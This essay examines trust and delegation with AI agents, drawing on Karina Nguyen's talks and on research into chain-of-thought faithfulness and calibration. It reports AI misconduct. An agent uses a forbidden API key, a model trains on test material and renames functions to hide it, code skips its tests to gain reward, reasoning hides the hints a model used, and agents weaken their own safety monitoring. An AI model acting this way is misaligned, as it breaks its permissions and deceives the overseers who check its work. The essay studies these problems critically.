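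OpenAI returned to the shared document in September 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate". Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* that the new workspace, called Space, contains Pages, which are documents that several people and AI can edit together. Users can leave comments and call on ChatGPT or OpenAI's agents for help. This is close to the document Nguyen described in her keynote, where several people and several AI editors work. At launch, OpenAI offered Space only to Pro, Business and Enterprise users.

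## How to earn trust before handing work to an agent

Nguyen's sequence runs from one-off actions to collaboration and then to delegation, and Canvas belongs to the collaboration stage. She told Latent Space that many people in AI were keen to delegate everything, but that collaboration was one of the main milestones to reach first.

### Getting to know a new colleague

Nguyen said she would need to trust an agent before giving it her passwords or credit card, and that she would build that trust as she does with people. Two people starting a project together might spend the first two weeks learning how each prefers to work and communicate, and then adapt. After enough consistent effort, each becomes willing to leave things to the other.

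An agent will probably learn what a user wants much faster than the user learns how reliable the agent is. Nguyen suggested that users could show an agent how they like to book flights. After a few trips, it might well know that someone hates early departures. But if it gets the date wrong on one booking in 50, the user has a 94% chance of seeing no mistakes in the first three bookings. The user would need to see about 150 bookings without an error to be fairly sure that the error rate was below one in 50.

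People can also delegate with less trust if they limit the damage an agent can do. A user can give an agent a prepaid card, or let it write emails but not send them. The easier it is to undo a mistake, the sooner it makes sense to delegate. Nguyen's sequence probably fits bank transfers better than first drafts of code, which the user can throw away.

### When an agent should ask

Nguyen wants an agent to judge whether it has enough information to succeed and to ask a follow-up question if it doesn't. She doesn't want it to disappear for five minutes and return with a mediocre answer because it lacked context.

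How much an agent should ask depends partly on how long the job is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has misunderstood, and a misunderstanding wastes the whole run. The expected waste is 15 seconds on a five-minute job and 30 minutes on a ten-hour job, so a question that takes the user a minute to answer is worth asking only on the longer job. An agent should ask before making an irreversible payment, however little time the payment takes.

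Noticing that something is missing is harder, and Nguyen called it an open research question. Rank and colleagues describe an example in *PostTrainBench*. They told one agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, not to use an OpenAI access key to generate training data. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted the ban and chose another method. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts, it used the key to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the ban had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still refer to. If so, the agent had no reason to ask, because it couldn't tell that anything was missing. A key that worked only for permitted purposes would have been safer than a rule the agent had to remember.

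### When the user can't check the answer

In her February 2025 keynote, Nguyen discussed letting a model research or write code on its own for ten hours. She said the bottleneck was trust. She proposed giving people new ways to verify and edit what the model produces, and to correct it as the work goes on. In Canvas, for example, a user could ask ChatGPT to verify part of a report, and she imagined adding a second model as a critic.

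Corrections during the work are valuable because early mistakes spread. If an agent misreads a spreadsheet column in the first hour of a ten-hour task, the remaining nine hours of analysis may depend on that error. But a user who has to watch for all ten hours hasn't delegated much. A sensible compromise is for the agent to stop at a few points where mistakes are easy to see and would cause serious problems if left uncorrected, such as after it has chosen its data.

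This remedy depends on people recognising mistakes, and Nguyen doubts that they always can. She told Latent Space that she sometimes couldn't tell whether o1 had answered a hard science question correctly, because she isn't an expert. In her Stanford lecture, she added medicine and financial analysis as examples. She thinks this makes alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it) more important. Someone who can't catch a wrong answer relies on the model not to produce answers that only look right.

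Training can encourage those answers. Nguyen showed the students a case of reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task. The model was supposed to make code pass its tests, but it wrote a function that skipped them, which looks like success to a user who can't read code.

*PostTrainBench* shows the same problem in stronger agents. (AI Engineer calls it Thoughtful's project, but five of its seven authors, including both lead authors, work in Tübingen.) Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score and the most flags for training on test material, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions from the test, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues caught this by having another model audit the agents' code, and they gave the offending runs the untrained model's score. Such an audit is probably more useful to a non-expert than an edit button, although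 the auditing model can make mistakes too.

### What streamed reasoning tells the user

When OpenAI was preparing o1, the model could take from 15 seconds to 30 minutes to answer. Nguyen worked on a display that streamed summaries of its reasoning during the wait, which she described mainly as a way to make waiting less boring and help people adjust to an "alien" technology. But users who see sensible steps will naturally take them as evidence that the answer is sound. That is reasonable only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. The summary must also be accurate, since it can omit parts of the full reasoning.

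Nguyen knew about this problem because she had co-authored two papers on it at Anthropic. One of them, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested whether altering a model's reasoning changed its answers. Nguyen was one of 30 authors, and Lanham ran the experiments. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets and wrote about four sentences of reasoning for each question. The researchers then cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with dots.

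In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's working, the model arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%. Here the reasoning clearly affected the answer.

The model's written reasoning often made no difference to its answer. On three sets of school science questions, reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so it probably had the answer already and wrote an explanation to go with it. For algebra, reasoning raised its score from 28% to 43%. Using dots in place of the reasoning brought no improvement, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit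 seems to come from its content.

Larger models looked worse, because on seven of the eight sets a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed its answer after reasoning less often than one with 13 billion. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objects that such a measure may partly reflect how accurate a model is. A strong model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so its answers change less even if its explanations reflect how it reached them. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't make the displayed reasoning a reliable basis for trust. As models improve, more questions become easy for them while staying hard for the user, and on those questions the visible steps may have little to do with the answer.

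In the other paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to make reasoning more faithful. They had a model answer 1,200 questions in several ways, including by breaking each question into smaller ones. To decide whether the Shins formed before Paramore, for instance, the model first generated subquestions about when each band formed. It answered these subquestions either all in one context that included the original question, or each in a separate context. The researchers also tried suggesting a wrong answer to the model.

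| How the model reasoned | Correct answers | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The researchers never saw the model mention the user's suggestion in its reasoning, even though the suggestion clearly swayed it. Answering each subquestion in a separate context helped, because a model working out when the Shins formed couldn't see what the user believed. This lowered accuracy by about four points, which seems acceptable where mistakes are serious. Subquestions also fit Nguyen's remedy, because a non-expert can look up when a band formed. But listing questions and answers isn't enough by itself, since with everything in one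 context the model was even easier to mislead than with ordinary reasoning.

Both papers used models that were prompted to reason, whereas o1 and its successors learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models of the newer kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted hints in questions and found that, even with this training, the models usually didn't mention the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

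Nguyen told the Stanford students about an OpenAI paper on monitoring reasoning models, which found that a model may learn to hide its intentions if trainers reward it for harmless-looking reasoning. Reasoning can still expose misconduct, though. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote down that generating data was banned and later wrote that it planned to generate data, and anyone reading along in 2026 could have stopped it. Streamed reasoning is therefore useful because a worrying step is a good reason to intervene, although reassuring steps are only weak evidence that all is well.

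### Highlighting what the model is sure of

Nguyen also described a display that would highlight each claim according to the model's confidence in it. She called the idea speculative, said nobody had deployed it, and wondered whether people would find it useful.

Whether readers can rely on the highlighting depends first on calibration, the match between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a report contains 20 claims that the model marks as 85% certain, about 3 should be wrong. If only 65% of such claims are true, about 7 are wrong, and the highlighting steers the reader away from them. A reader who checked all 20 would probably notice, but the display is meant to make that unnecessary.

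Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that is right 85% of the time could give all 20 claims in a report the same 85% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, but the reader wouldn't know which ones to check. Marking 12 of them as 98% certain and the other 8 as 65% would be far more helpful. There would still be about 3 errors, but nearly all would be among those 8.

Figures on how often models guess may look like a test of calibration. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model guessed instead of admitting it didn't know. The firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). It reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra the following month in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

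These differences are large, and they matter to anyone who wants an agent to indicate when it lacks information. But they don't measure calibration, because they leave out the model's stated confidence. A model that guessed every time would be perfectly calibrated if it labeled each guess 20% certain and got a fifth of them right. Another model could rarely guess but still be poorly calibrated, marking claims as 85% certain when only 65% are true. To test Nguyen's display, a builder would have to compare the stated percentages with how often the claims are true, in the field where people will use it.

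### Are false answers a safety problem?

In *Is reducing AI hallucinations a capability or a safety feature?*, Nguyen (2023) objected to separating capability from safety because doing so suggests that more advanced AI must be less safe. (Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.) Some of her friends thought it was wrong to launch any new AI capability. She shared their worries about powerful systems but preferred careful development to none. (The essay is dated 17 May 2023, but her newsletter's archive lists it under May 2024.)

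The guessing figures help answer Nguyen's question. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, compares false answers to a student's guesses on a multiple-choice test. A model that can't answer 40 questions and guesses wrongly on 20 of them can improve in two ways. It can learn more facts, which is a gain in capability, or it can learn to admit ignorance, which makes it more honest without teaching it anything about the world. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, likewise treats hallucinations as both a limitation and a misalignment. Nguyen is right that the same improvement can serve both aims. A builder still needs to know which fault a model has, because more knowledge won't stop it from bluffing on the questions it still can't answer.

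### Does a good record justify delegation?

Nguyen thinks consistency creates trust, but it can also make people stop paying attention. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught far fewer of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only job, they did well in both conditions. Reading an agent's report is different from watching a gauge, but the result is worrying for delegation because people delegate so that they can do something else. Random checks of finished work would help, especially after a long run without mistakes.

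A good record may also be a poor guide to how an agent will act in unfamiliar situations. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI found agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. A colleague who has handled routine requests well for a year usually has some sense of what those requests don't permit. A colleague also remains the same person, whereas a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, which makes the old record less reliable. Nguyen's essay allows for this when it describes alignment as work that may never end.

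The best case for delegating sooner comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That still means twice as many reversals, and reversals include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Even so, the result is impressive and hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation must wait for trust to develop gradually. The developers could read the code they were approving, a protection that Nguyen's non-experts lack. But they increased their use of AI because their employer told them to, whether or not they had come to trust it.
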